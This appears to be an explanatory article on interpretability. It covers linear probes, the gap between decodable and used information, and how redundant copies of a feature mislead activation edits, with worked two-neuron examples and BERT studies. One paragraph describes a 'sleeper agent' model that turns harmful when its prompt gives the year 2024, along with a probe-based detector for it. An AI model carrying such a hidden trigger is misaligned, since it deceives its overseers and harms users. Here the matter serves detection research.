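# Redundant encoding in neural networks and why a probe may read a copy of a feature that the model never uses

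## What is a probe, and when does a model use what a probe finds?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of an input from the internal numbers a neural network computes while processing it. The input might be a sentence, and the property whether its subject is singular or plural. If the probe predicts well, the network's internal numbers carry information about the property, but this doesn't show that the network uses that information to produce its output. This is partly because a network can hold the same information in several places. With this redundancy, the probe may read one copy while the network uses another.

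### The parts of a network

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a non-linear function, often one that turns negative values into zero. Neurons form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The activation at a layer is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the network computes there for a given input. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations vary with the input, and researchers train probes on these activations.

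Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of "Vernon Dursley", which a model may receive as the four tokens "Vern", "on", "Durs" and "ley". Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that keeps a separate activation for every token at every layer. BERT, a transformer from 2018 that fills in masked-out words, is often studied in probing research. Its standard version has twelve layers and represents each token with 768 numbers at each layer.

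Two kinds of component do the work inside a transformer layer. An attention head moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a set of weights over the tokens in the text, and then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. A feed-forward block handles each token on its own, expanding the vector to a larger size, applying a non-linear function and shrinking the result back. Heads and blocks alike add their output to a running vector at each token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describe a layer with two equations, which in simplified notation and without the normalisation steps are:

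h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer and h″ is the stream as it leaves. Each component only adds to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the token's initial vector plus everything earlier heads and blocks have written. Information written early therefore stays in the stream until a later component cancels it, even if nothing downstream reads it. This alone is a reason to expect probes to sometimes find what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information.

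### Training and scoring a probe

Grammatical number is a convenient test case because English verbs must agree with their subjects and the network's behaviour is easy to check. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) used sentences such as "The author that the teacher admires is happy", where a second noun stands between the subject and its verb. They ran these sentences through BERT, recorded the activation at the subject's token in a chosen layer, and labelled each activation singular or plural. Each trial used a fresh sample of 4,000 activations, balanced between the two labels.

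A linear probe gives an activation z the score w·z + b, where w is a vector of weights, one for each number in z, and b is a constant. The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability, here the probability that the subject is plural. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts w and b, but not the network's own weights, so that the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The vector w defines a direction in the space of activations, called the probe direction, and the probe ranks activations by how far they lie along it.

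Researchers then score the probe on examples held out of training, because a probe with 768 weights can fit quirks of its training set. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of examples the probe classifies correctly. Accuracy should be compared with a baseline. Guessing gives 50% on balanced data, but if nine in ten subjects are singular, a probe that always answers "singular" reaches 90%.

Another common score is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of plural examples that the probe labels plural against the share of singular examples that it mislabels as plural, as the cut-off moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random plural example scores higher than a random singular one, so random guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three plural sentences score 2.1, 0.4 and −0.3, and three singular ones score 0.1, −0.6 and −1.5.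 With the cut-off at zero, the probe gets four of the six right, an accuracy of 67%. But the plural sentence scores higher in eight of the nine plural–singular pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

By such measures, grammatical number is very easy to find in BERT. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) found that linear probes on the activations of nouns and unmasked verbs removed nearly all uncertainty about number at every layer. When the verb was masked, the probes got no information about number from its initial vector, which is the same for every masked word, but they got steadily more from later layers, which brought in information from the rest of the sentence.

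The word "probe" in this sense goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network to take readings without influencing what they measure. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 99% on the raw image to 31% after the last block of layers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces the technique itself to two papers from 2015, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

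### From decodable to used

A property is decodable when a probe can predict it from a network's activations better than chance. Belinkov traces the method's main weakness to its two separate training runs. The first trains the network on its task, and the second trains the probe on the finished network's activations without using the network's output. The probe's accuracy therefore measures a correlation between the activations and the property.

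Alain and Bengio placed probes in a network for recognising handwritten digits before it had received any training. Its random layers still reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%, so the digit could be decoded from a network that had not yet learned to use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a trained model answered wrongly, a linear probe on its final layer could still identify the right answer with 73.9% accuracy in one setting, against a chance level of about 2%. The paper takes this as evidence that the information was present but not used. The probe result alone does not quite show this, since the information may have pushed the output part of the way towards the right answer but been outweighed by a stronger influence.

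Decodability is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally when its prompt gives the year as 2023 and turns harmful when the year is 2024. The detector's direction was the mean activation over prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" to questions such as whether it is doing something dangerous, minus the mean over prompts in which it answers "no". Its AUROC in spotting the triggered behaviour was above 99%. Such a detector only has to fire at the right time, which it can do without tracking the cause of the behaviour. Someone who wants to explain the behaviour, or to change it by editing the activation, also needs to know whether the model uses what the detector reads.

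To say what "used" means, cut the network in two at some layer. The part before the cut, the encoder, turns the input into an activation z, and the remainder M turns z into the output M(z). Now split z into an encoding c of the property and everything else, r. In most work c is the part of z that lies along a direction or within a small set of directions, rather than a particular group of neurons. The network uses c if some change to c alone changes the output:

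M(c′, r) ≠ M(c, r)

The new value c′ should be one that the encoding could plausibly take, such as its value for a plural subject when the actual subject is singular. Pushing activations far enough in an arbitrary direction will change the output of almost any network, so that kind of change reveals little about the property. How the output changes also matters. If c encodes number and M uses it to conjugate verbs, changing c from singular to plural should turn "is" into "are" and leave the rest of the prediction mostly unchanged.

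Hao and Linzen ran this test on BERT. They trained a probe for subject number, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until they had eight directions. They then subtracted α times each activation's component along those directions. Setting α = 1 removes the component, α = 2 reverses it, and larger values reverse and enlarge it. Their strongest results came with α = 5. Before the edit, BERT preferred the correct verb form in 91.7% of sentences. After an edit to all tokens at layer 8, it preferred the wrong form in 84.6%. If accuracy had only fallen to about 50%, the edit would have removed the information about number without replacing it with the opposite number.

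On words other than nouns and verbs, the same edit had no effect on BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. An edit along eight random directions multiplied perplexity on the same words by 52.8 on average. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation for the flipped verbs.

On this definition, a model uses a property only by using a particular encoding of it. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding "functional" if the model relies on it and "spurious" if a probe can read it but the model does not rely on it. When they removed from BERT's nouns the directions that encode number in nouns, the model got worse at choosing verb forms, if the edit was made in the first eight layers. When they removed from the same nouns the directions that encode number in verbs, performance did not suffer. They also point out that a model can use a property at an activation only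 if the property can be extracted there, so decodability is necessary for use but not sufficient. This applies to extraction by any method, and a linear probe can miss a property that the network uses but stores in a non-linear form.

Use can also be defined in terms of gradients. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) say that a model uses an encoding when the derivative of M with respect to that encoding is not zero, meaning that a tiny change to c changes the output. Derivatives take little compute and don't require the researcher to choose c′, but they describe only the effect of tiny changes around the actual activation. Suppose the probability of "are" is σ(12c), with c = 1 for plural subjects and c = −1 for singular ones. For a plural subject, the probability is 0.999994 and the derivative is about 0.00007, which suggests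 that c hardly matters. Yet flipping c to −1 lowers the probability to 0.000006. The derivative is small because the output is saturated, meaning it is already so close to its maximum that small changes to c hardly affect it. If the network clips its values at a fixed limit, the derivative can be exactly zero in such a case.

Gradients can also overstate a direction's importance. The output may have a steep slope along a direction in which real activations rarely vary, so the slope makes no difference on actual inputs. Barez and colleagues cite a related problem with saliency maps, which use gradients to mark the important parts of an input but can highlight features the model is insensitive to. A full-sized edit is the better test when it is feasible.

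### Kinds of edit, and two kinds of error

Researchers change activations in several ways, depending on what they want to learn:

- A counterfactual edit makes the activation encode another value of the property, such as plural instead of singular.
- Erasure removes the property from the activation altogether; for a single probe direction w it replaces z with z − (w·z/‖w‖²)w, after which the probe gives every input the same score.
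- Ablation switches off a component or a direction by setting it to zero, to its average, or to a value from another input.
- Patching replaces an activation, or part of one, with its value from another input, to see whether the output shifts towards the output for that other input.
- Steering adds a fixed direction v to the activation, giving z + αv, in order to push the output towards a concept.

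All of these methods can go wrong, because a researcher has to choose the layer, token and direction to edit, and often takes the direction from a probe.

A probe can accurately predict a property that the model ignores, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the property. Examining the probe's weights doesn't solve this problem. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found, for a probe of truthfulness, that the features that line up with the weights need not be the ones that drive the output. High accuracy may even come partly from the probe's own capacity to memorise, in which case an explanation based on the probe describes the probe rather than the model. Researchers check for memorisation by training the probe on random labels.

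The opposite error, a false negative, is to conclude that a model does not use a property when the edit merely missed the encoding it uses. Hao and Linzen came close to a clear example. Their edit had no effect on verb choice in BERT's top three layers, which could have suggested that these layers do not use a linear encoding of number. But they had taken the directions for that edit from activations at the subject's token. When they took new directions from the masked verb's position and edited there, accuracy at layer 12 dropped to 7.6%. They accept that their method can never prove that BERT does not use a linear encoding, because an edit may fail when the search for directions has missed that encoding. Tucker and colleagues argue that redundancy can produce the same error even when the layer and token are right, because the edit may change the copy that the probe reads while the rest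 of the network reads another, leaving the output unchanged.

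## How can a probe read a copy that the model ignores?

Tucker and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case. A probe is trained to predict the grammatical structure of a sentence such as "the girl saw the boy with the telescope", in which either person may have the telescope. Suppose a vector z_dep encodes this structure, and the activation z at some layer is that vector written twice, z = [z_dep, z_dep]. The model's later layers read only the first copy, so changing the second doesn't affect the output. The probe could predict the structure equally well from either copy, so it may learn to rely on the second.

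A researcher who wants to know whether the model uses the structure now edits z to encode the other reading of the sentence. Tucker and colleagues do this by gradient descent on the activation itself, leaving the probe's weights alone. Each step is

z ← z − η∇L(p(z), s′)

where p(z) is the probe's prediction, s′ is the structure the researcher wants, L measures the error between the two, and η is a small step size. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each number in z, which gives the rate at which the error changes with that number. Because the probe ignores the first copy, every entry for that copy is zero, and the copy stays as it was however many steps the researcher takes. The second copy shifts until the probe predicts s′. The later layers then work from an unchanged first copy and produce exactly the same output as before. The result is a false negative.

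The argument requires the probe to depend mostly on a copy that the model ignores. It also applies to non-linear probes, such as the three-layer networks that Tucker and colleagues used. They say that a probe may "arbitrarily" come to use any informative part of the activation, but how arbitrary the choice is depends on how the researcher trains the probe.

### Two exact copies

Let both neurons, z₁ and z₂, equal a, where a is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The model reads only z₁ and gives "are" a probability of σ(4z₁), which is 98% for plural subjects and 2% for singular ones. A linear probe, leaving out the constant b, computes the score

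w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ = (w₁ + w₂)a

The probe's score depends only on the sum of its two weights. The pairs (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all give every plural subject a score of 2 and every singular subject a score of −2, so they have the same accuracy, AUROC and training error. A held-out test set can't distinguish them either.

The pairs differ once a researcher edits the activation. The gradient of the score with respect to z is the weight vector w itself, so an edit along the gradient moves each neuron in proportion to its weight. To reverse the score exactly, the researcher subtracts twice the activation's component along w, as Hao and Linzen did with α = 2:

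z′ = z − 2(w·z/‖w‖²)w

Take a plural subject, z = (1, 1), and the weights (0, 2). Then w·z = 2 and ‖w‖² = 4, so z′ = (1, 1) − 2 × (2/4) × (0, 2) = (1, −1). The other pairs follow in the same way:

| Probe weights | Activation after the edit | Probe's score | Model's probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (−1, 1) | −2 | 2% |
| (0, 2) | (1, −1) | −2 | 98% |
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −2 | 2% |
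| (5, −3) | (0.41, 1.35) | −2 | 84% |

With the weights (5, −3), both neurons are still positive after the edit. Either one alone would still indicate a plural subject, but the probe now predicts a singular one. The edit can also fail when both weights are positive, because z₁ changes sign only if w₁ is greater than (√2 − 1)w₂, or about 0.41w₂.

### How training picks the weights

With plain gradient descent, the starting weights determine how the total weight is split between w₁ and w₂. The gradient for w₁ is the slope of the error times z₁, and the gradient for w₂ is the same slope times z₂. Since z₁ = z₂ on every example, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value.

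Suppose the probe minimises the squared error (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so that its ideal score is a, and starts from (−0.5, 0.3) with a step size of 0.1. The gradient for each weight is 2 × (−0.2 − 1) = −2.4, so the first step adds 0.24 to both and gives (−0.26, 0.54). The second adds 0.144 to both and gives (−0.116, 0.684). Because every step changes both weights equally, their difference stays at −0.8, and training converges to (0.1, 0.9), where the sum is 1. Moving the activations (1, 1) along these weights until the score reverses gives (0.76, −1.20), and the model still gives "are" a probability of 95%. If the probe had started from (0.3, −0.5), it would have ended at (0.9, 0.1), and the same kind of edit would have lowered the probability to 1%.

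Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove the general result in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. When many weight vectors fit the data perfectly under a loss such as squared error, gradient descent ends at the one closest to its starting point, whatever the step size. This happens because every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, which here all lie on the line through (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

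Most classification probes use the logistic loss, for which the starting point matters less. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a linear probe can separate the classes perfectly, its weights grow without limit and their direction approaches that of the separator with the widest margin, which in the example is the even split. Starting from (−0.5, 0.3) with the same step size, the weights reach about (2.2, 3.0) after 1,000 steps and (4.6, 5.4) after 100,000. The difference between them stays at −0.8 while their sum keeps growing, so the difference matters less and less. The direction converges slowly, at a rate of 1/log(t) after t steps according to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018). But the score-reversing edit needs only roughly balanced weights, and in this example it starts to change the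 sign of z₁ after about 40 training steps.

The starting weights in the example are also unusually large. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, by default draws the starting weights of a linear layer with 768 inputs from between −0.036 and 0.036. Two weights can therefore differ by at most about 0.07, and the squared-error probe ends no further from an even split than (0.46, 0.54). So random starting weights are a weak explanation for a lopsided result when the probe is linear and the copies are exact. They are a more plausible explanation for non-linear probes. Each unit in the first layer of such a probe still receives equal gradients for the two copies, but the starting weights can make up a larger part of the trained weights.

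Researchers often add an L2 penalty, proportional to w₁² + w₂², to the training error to discourage large weights. Among weights that sum to 1, w₁² + w₂² is 1 for (0, 1), 0.82 for (0.1, 0.9) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so the penalty favors an even split. Gradient descent approaches that split slowly. With a penalty strength of 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies w₁ − w₂ by 0.998, so the difference takes about 350 steps to halve. A probe that stops training early therefore keeps part of the initial difference between its weights.

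An L1 penalty is proportional to |w₁| + |w₂|, which equals 1 for all of those splits. The penalty therefore doesn't favour any split in which both weights have the same sign, but it rules out pairs with opposite signs, such as (2.5, −1.5), where the sum is 4. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove both results for linear regression with identical inputs.

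With an L1 penalty alone, how the weight is split depends on the algorithm. In the lecture notes *Stability and the elastic net*, Breheny uses the same two data points as this example and points out that coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, gives different answers depending on the order of the inputs. Starting from zero with a penalty strength of 0.1, it raises w₁ to 0.9, cannot lower the penalized loss by raising w₂, and stops at (0.9, 0). If the neurons are in the opposite order, all the weight goes to z₂. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that another algorithm, LARS, spreads the same total over as many weights as possible. In this example, LARS would return (0.45, 0.45). Adding even a small L2 penalty to the L1 penalty makes the even split the only solution.

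An even split of weights helps only if the copies have the same scale. Suppose z₂ is an exact but fainter copy, so that z = (a, 0.1a). With an L2 penalty, the probe's weight on the larger copy is 10 times its weight on the fainter one, and reversing the score takes (1, 0.1) to (−1, −0.1), which is correct for both neurons. But many researchers first standardise the activations, dividing each neuron by its standard deviation. The two neurons then have identical values, and each gets a weight of 0.5. On the original scale, these weights are 0.5 and 5, and the same edit takes (1, 0.1) to (0.96, −0.30), which hardly changes z₁. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, warns about this effect. Jiang trained a probe on a pretrained Mamba model (a language model that works without attention) to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. The activations varied no more along the probe's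 direction than along a random one.

Experiments on larger networks also show that accurate probes can have different directions. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) repeated its probes with five random seeds on a network that solves mazes. Several probes reached 78% to 85% accuracy, but their directions varied across seeds. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used three training methods to predict which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B would follow. All three reached balanced accuracies between 81% and 97%, but with different directions. These accuracies come from three different layers, so the training method may not account for the whole difference. Neither result shows that the probes found separate copies, because noise in the training data can also change a probe's direction.

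### Copies with different amounts of noise

Copies of a feature in a trained network are unlikely to be exact, and if one is cleaner than the other, training puts some pressure on the model to use it. Suppose the two copies are z₁ = a + e₁ and z₂ = a + e₂, where a is the feature and e₁ and e₂ are independent noise terms with variances 1 and 0.01, and the model still reads z₁, the noisier copy.

The probe's score is now (w₁ + w₂)a plus noise with variance w₁² + 0.01w₂². Hold the sum of the weights at 1 and look for the least noise. At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one neuron to the other leaves the variance unchanged, so the two derivatives must be equal:

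2w₁ = 0.02w₂, and therefore w₂ = 100w₁

The best combination gives z₂ 100 times the weight of the noisy copy. This follows from weighting each measurement by the inverse of its noise variance, a special case of a general formula for the direction that best detects a property. The noisy copy adds very little to the prediction, since the squared signal divided by the noise variance is 100 for z₂ alone and 101 for the best combination.

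Now reverse the score at z = (1, 1) with w = (1, 100):

w·z = 1 + 100 = 101

‖w‖² = 1 + 10,000 = 10,001

2(w·z)/‖w‖² = 202/10,001 ≈ 0.0202

z′ ≈ (1 − 0.0202 × 1, 1 − 0.0202 × 100) ≈ (0.98, −1.02)

The new score is 0.98 − 102 ≈ −101, so the probe now predicts a singular subject as confidently as it predicted a plural one before. The model's probability of "are" fell from 98.2% to 98.1%. Unlike the choice between exact copies, this result doesn't depend on the random seed. Any method that finds the best linear weights will produce it, and more training data will make it more reliable.

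A penalty can help here at some cost in accuracy. For a probe that minimises squared error, with an L2 penalty of strength μ per example, the best weights satisfy

(2 + μ)w₁ + w₂ = 1

w₁ + (1.01 + μ)w₂ = 1

where 2 and 1.01 are the total variances of the two neurons and the coefficients of 1 are their covariance. Subtracting one equation from the other gives (1 + μ)w₁ = (0.01 + μ)w₂. Without a penalty this is 1:100 again. With μ = 0.1 it is 1:10, and with μ = 1 it is about 1:2, at which point the edit takes (1, 1) to (−0.21, −1.40) and the model prefers "is". If the noise is normally distributed, this heavily penalised probe is still right 99.8% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the best one. A researcher who chose the penalty by accuracy alone would choose the probe that fails.

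Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied a related problem in trained networks. They split the activations into principal directions, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations vary without correlation, and show that a penalised regression probe gives each one the weight

w = covariance with the property / (variance + λ/n)

for penalty strength λ and n examples. Without a penalty, a direction that barely varies can get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance. It may contribute almost nothing to the prediction and still dominate the weight vector, and so the edit.

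Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that predicts the output of a random process with three hidden states, where the correct output after any edit is known exactly. Without a penalty, the probe's squared error was about 0.0001, but the error of the network's output after an edit was 0.21. With a penalty, the probe's error rose to 0.004 and the output error fell to 0.002. In Llama-2-7B, they probed for the birth year of named people, then transplanted the component along the probe direction from one person's activation to another's. The unpenalised direction moved the predicted decade no closer to the source person's than making no edit (a squared error of 13.7), while the penalised one roughly halved the error, to 7.1. They picked the penalty that made the edits work best, so these figures show what a well-chosen penalty can achieve. Much stronger penalties made the edits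 worse. Their quiet directions may not be copies in the sense of the two-neuron example, since some carry only a chance correlation with the property, but the edit fails for the same reason, which is that it follows the probe's weights rather than the model's.

### Sums, differences and what counts as a copy

The example with exact copies looks different in other coordinates. Instead of z₁ and z₂, describe the activation by half the sum and half the difference of the neurons:

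s = (z₁ + z₂)/2

d = (z₁ − z₂)/2

On every real input, s = a and d = 0. The probe's score can be written as (w₁ + w₂)s + (w₁ − w₂)d, so its weight on d is w₁ − w₂, which gradient descent left at its starting value. Since d is always 0 in the training data, the data can't determine what that weight should be.

We also cannot tell from a model's behaviour on real inputs which copy it reads. A model that reads z₁ computes s + d, one that reads z₂ computes s − d, and one that reads their average computes s. These are identical on real inputs, where d = 0. Saying that the model reads copy 1 is therefore a prediction about what it would do if the copies differed, which never happens on real inputs. The edit that reverses z₂ alone makes them differ, with s = 0 and d = 1.

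In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that repeatedly replacing single coordinates of one real activation with those of another will produce some results outside the set of real activations, unless that set is a box with its sides along the axes. If the real activations fill a circle of radius 1, for example, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues regard some of these departures as harmless, including any change that would leave the output the same on every input. If a model reads only z₁, every change to z₂ is harmless in this sense. But the unchanged output is evidence only about z₂, and a researcher who takes it as evidence about grammatical number will be misled.

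In the new coordinates, only s encodes number, so there aren't two copies. Changing s from 1 to −1 while keeping d at 0 gives (−1, −1), the activation of a real singular subject, and all of the models above then switch to "is". Conversely, if a network stores number in one neuron, as (√2·a, 0), turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two copies, (a, a). Whether an activation contains copies therefore depends partly on which coordinates the researcher uses to describe it.

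Some coordinates matter more than others because the network treats them separately. For example, a non-linear function may act on each neuron by itself, or an attention head may read one token and not another. Independent noise also makes copies distinguishable. If the noise in the noisy example is normally distributed, a model that reads z₁ chooses the wrong verb for 16% of real inputs. Its mistakes follow the noise in z₁, so its ordinary behaviour reveals which copy it reads. The edited state (0.98, −1.02) also becomes possible, because about one singular subject in 40 has a z₁ of 0.98 or higher.

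### What different models would do

The table below again uses exact copies and a plural subject, z = (1, 1). Each model reads a value x and gives "are" a probability of σ(4x), which is 98% for every model before any edit. The last two models normally read one copy but fall back to the other if the first copy's value is within 0.5 of zero. Each entry is the probability of "are" after an edit. Reversing a copy sets it to −1, and erasing it sets it to 0.

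| The model reads | Reverse copy 2 | Reverse copy 1 | Erase copy 2 | Erase copy 1 | Erase both | Reverse both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 98% | 2% | 98% | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| Copy 2 | 2% | 98% | 50% | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| The average | 50% | 50% | 88% | 88% | 50% | 2% |
| Copy 1, or copy 2 as a fallback | 98% | 2% | 98% | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| Copy 2, or copy 1 as a fallback | 2% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 50% | 2% |

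A researcher whose probe reads copy 2 sees only the columns in which copy 2 alone changes. If the model reads the average, reversing copy 2 makes the two copies cancel out, which brings the probability to 50%, the same result as erasing number altogether. If the model has a fallback, erasing either copy has no effect, even the copy the model normally reads. The fallback never operates on real inputs, where the copies agree and neither is close to zero. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted similar pathways in language models, which are inactive on ordinary prompts but become active when an edit pushes the model into an unusual state.

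Jiang uses the same two-copy activation to show how a researcher could notice the problem. After erasing the copy that the probe reads, the researcher trains a new probe on what remains. The new probe reads the other copy and is as accurate as the old one, so the edit did not remove the property. This test does not show which copy the model reads, because the new probe succeeds in every row of the table. Tucker and colleagues instead used dropout to try to train a probe that spreads its weight over all the informative parts of an activation. Their approach aims for the case in the table's last column, where all five models give the same answer.

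## Do trained networks store the same information more than once?

Researchers can usually read the same property from several parts of a layer in a trained network, but it is less clear how often those parts are interchangeable copies, like the two neurons in the worked example. To find out, they have estimated how much information two halves of an activation share, trained probes on random subsets of neurons, and ablated components one at a time and together.

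A better probe could find a second copy of a feature in the same activation, but editing that activation won't directly change a copy at another token or in another layer. Hao and Linzen, for example, found number encoded at both the subject and the masked verb. Sometimes the intact network has no second copy, and another component supplies the information only after a researcher removes the first copy. Editing the copy that the model uses can then leave the output almost unchanged.

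### Shared information in two halves of an activation

Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about a property D is its entropy, H(D) = −Σ p(d) ln p(d), where the sum runs over the property's possible values. The mutual information between D and an activation Z is

I(Z; D) = H(D) − H(D | Z)

where H(D | Z) is the average uncertainty about D that remains for someone who knows Z. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, number has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In the example with two exact copies, each neuron carries 0.69 nats about number, and the pair together also carries 0.69. The separate amounts add up to 1.39 nats, twice the true total, because the second neuron repeats the first.

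Tucker and colleagues applied this test to BERT. They took the 768 numbers that represent each token in the fourth layer and split them into the first 384 and the last 384. The property was a word's depth in the sentence's parse tree, meaning the number of grammatical links between the word and the root of the sentence. They compared the original BERT with a version that had further training on question answering and another that had further training on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their estimates, in nats, were:

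| Model | First half | Second half | Whole | Sum of the halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Language inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 5.0 |

The whole activation carries at most 0.1 nats more information than the more informative of its two halves, a difference within the variation between runs. In every model, the information in the two halves adds up to more than 2 nats above the information in the whole. Tucker and colleagues conclude only that the activations contain at least some redundancy.

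The estimates come from MINE, a method that trains a neural network to raise a lower bound on the mutual information. The true value for the whole activation could therefore be higher than 2.7 nats, which would shrink the overlap. In the original BERT, the whole activation would have to carry at least 4.8 nats to remove the overlap. But an activation can't carry more information about depth than the entropy of depth, and an entropy of 4.8 nats requires at least 122 different depths. A sentence of 30 words has at most 30 depths, which caps the entropy at 3.4 nats.

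A greater worry is that the estimates are too high. MINE's bound holds for exact averages, but on a finite sample the network can fit chance patterns and overestimate the information. Sixteen equally common depths would have an entropy of 2.77 nats, and the real entropy is probably lower because words are unlikely to be spread so evenly over so many depths. The absolute figures therefore call for caution, but the overlap would disappear only if the errors exceeded 2 nats.

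Even if the overlap is reliable, the two halves of an activation may not hold identical copies. One half might record that a noun ends in "-s", and the other that the word before it is "these". Both facts indicate a plural, so the halves share information about number, but a model could use either fact without the other. Alternatively, a network might store depth along a single direction across all 768 neurons. With little noise, either half would then reveal the depth, and a model that reads the direction would use both. The estimates can't distinguish these arrangements, and they don't involve the model's output.

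Overlap is even easier to find for simple properties. Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, probed small networks trained to drive through a simulated road junction, to test whether their activations encoded the presence of another car nearby. A yes-or-no property like this has an entropy of at most 0.69 nats, so if each half of an activation carries more than 0.35 nats of information about it, the two halves must share some of that information.

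### Random subsets of neurons

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes for new classification tasks on many random subsets of neurons from the last layer before the output in 30 image networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a probe using a random fifth of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's layer came within 5% of the accuracy it reached with all of them. Other random subsets of that size gave almost the same accuracy, so the information was not concentrated in a few special neurons.

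Nanda and colleagues also measured what share of the neurons they could discard at random while the probe kept 90% of its full-layer accuracy:

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
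| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

For CIFAR-10, these percentages leave about 100 to 200 neurons in every network, although the widest layer is more than ten times as wide as the narrowest. For the flower species, ResNet-50 needed about 1,600 neurons. A layer can therefore be very redundant for a coarse property and much less so for a detailed one. The smaller subsets also lost accuracy mostly on a few classes, so they were not complete copies of the layer.

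Nanda and colleagues then compared random neurons with random projections, in which each new number is a random mixture of all the neurons. Probes on neurons did much better than probes on the same number of mixtures. If the information had no particular relation to individual neurons, the two should have performed about equally well. The redundancy therefore seems to depend on how the network distributes information across neurons, and not only on the coordinates a researcher uses to describe the layer. Random subsets with more than about a fifth of the layer's neurons also nearly matched the same number of top principal directions, the directions along which the activations vary most.

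In the earlier *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues classed 85% of the neurons in BERT and XLNet as redundant, and could remove at least 92% when they selected neurons for a particular task. They chose which neurons to keep from all layers combined, which is a less demanding test of redundancy than keeping random neurons from one layer. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) reports that BERT also holds redundant information across tokens and layers.

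*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) ranked 352,256 feed-forward neurons in Llama2-7B by how well they indicated a language skill, then divided them into groups of 64. Accuracy fell only gradually from the best groups to the worst, and even the worst beat guessing. But the amount of redundancy differs between models. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cut the vectors that two models use to represent whole texts down to 128 numbers. gte-Qwen2 lost about 0.8 points of performance, while E5-large lost about 13, even though E5-large kept a larger share of its original vector.

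In most of these experiments the researchers trained a new classifier for each subset, so the results concern what can be decoded. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) comes closer to measuring what the network uses. It reports the effect of setting all but a random group of final-layer neurons to zero in wide image classifiers, while keeping each network's own output weights. Groups above a certain size performed like a complete network of that width. For a group of n neurons, the test error scaled as 1/√n, the rate at which random error shrinks in an average of n independent measurements. One would expect this if the output layer averages over many nearly equivalent groups. In that case, editing one small group would have little effect even though the network uses it.

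### Removing components singly and together

Ablation tests use directly, but removing one component at a time can miss redundancy. Suppose a model must choose between the names "Mary" and "John". A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. If Mary's logit exceeds John's by s, then Mary's probability, counting only these two names, is σ(s). Let the gap be −1 without two attention heads, A and B, and consider three ways in which the heads might contribute:

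- Parallel heads: A and B each add 4.
- Backup: A adds 4, and B adds 4 only if A is missing.
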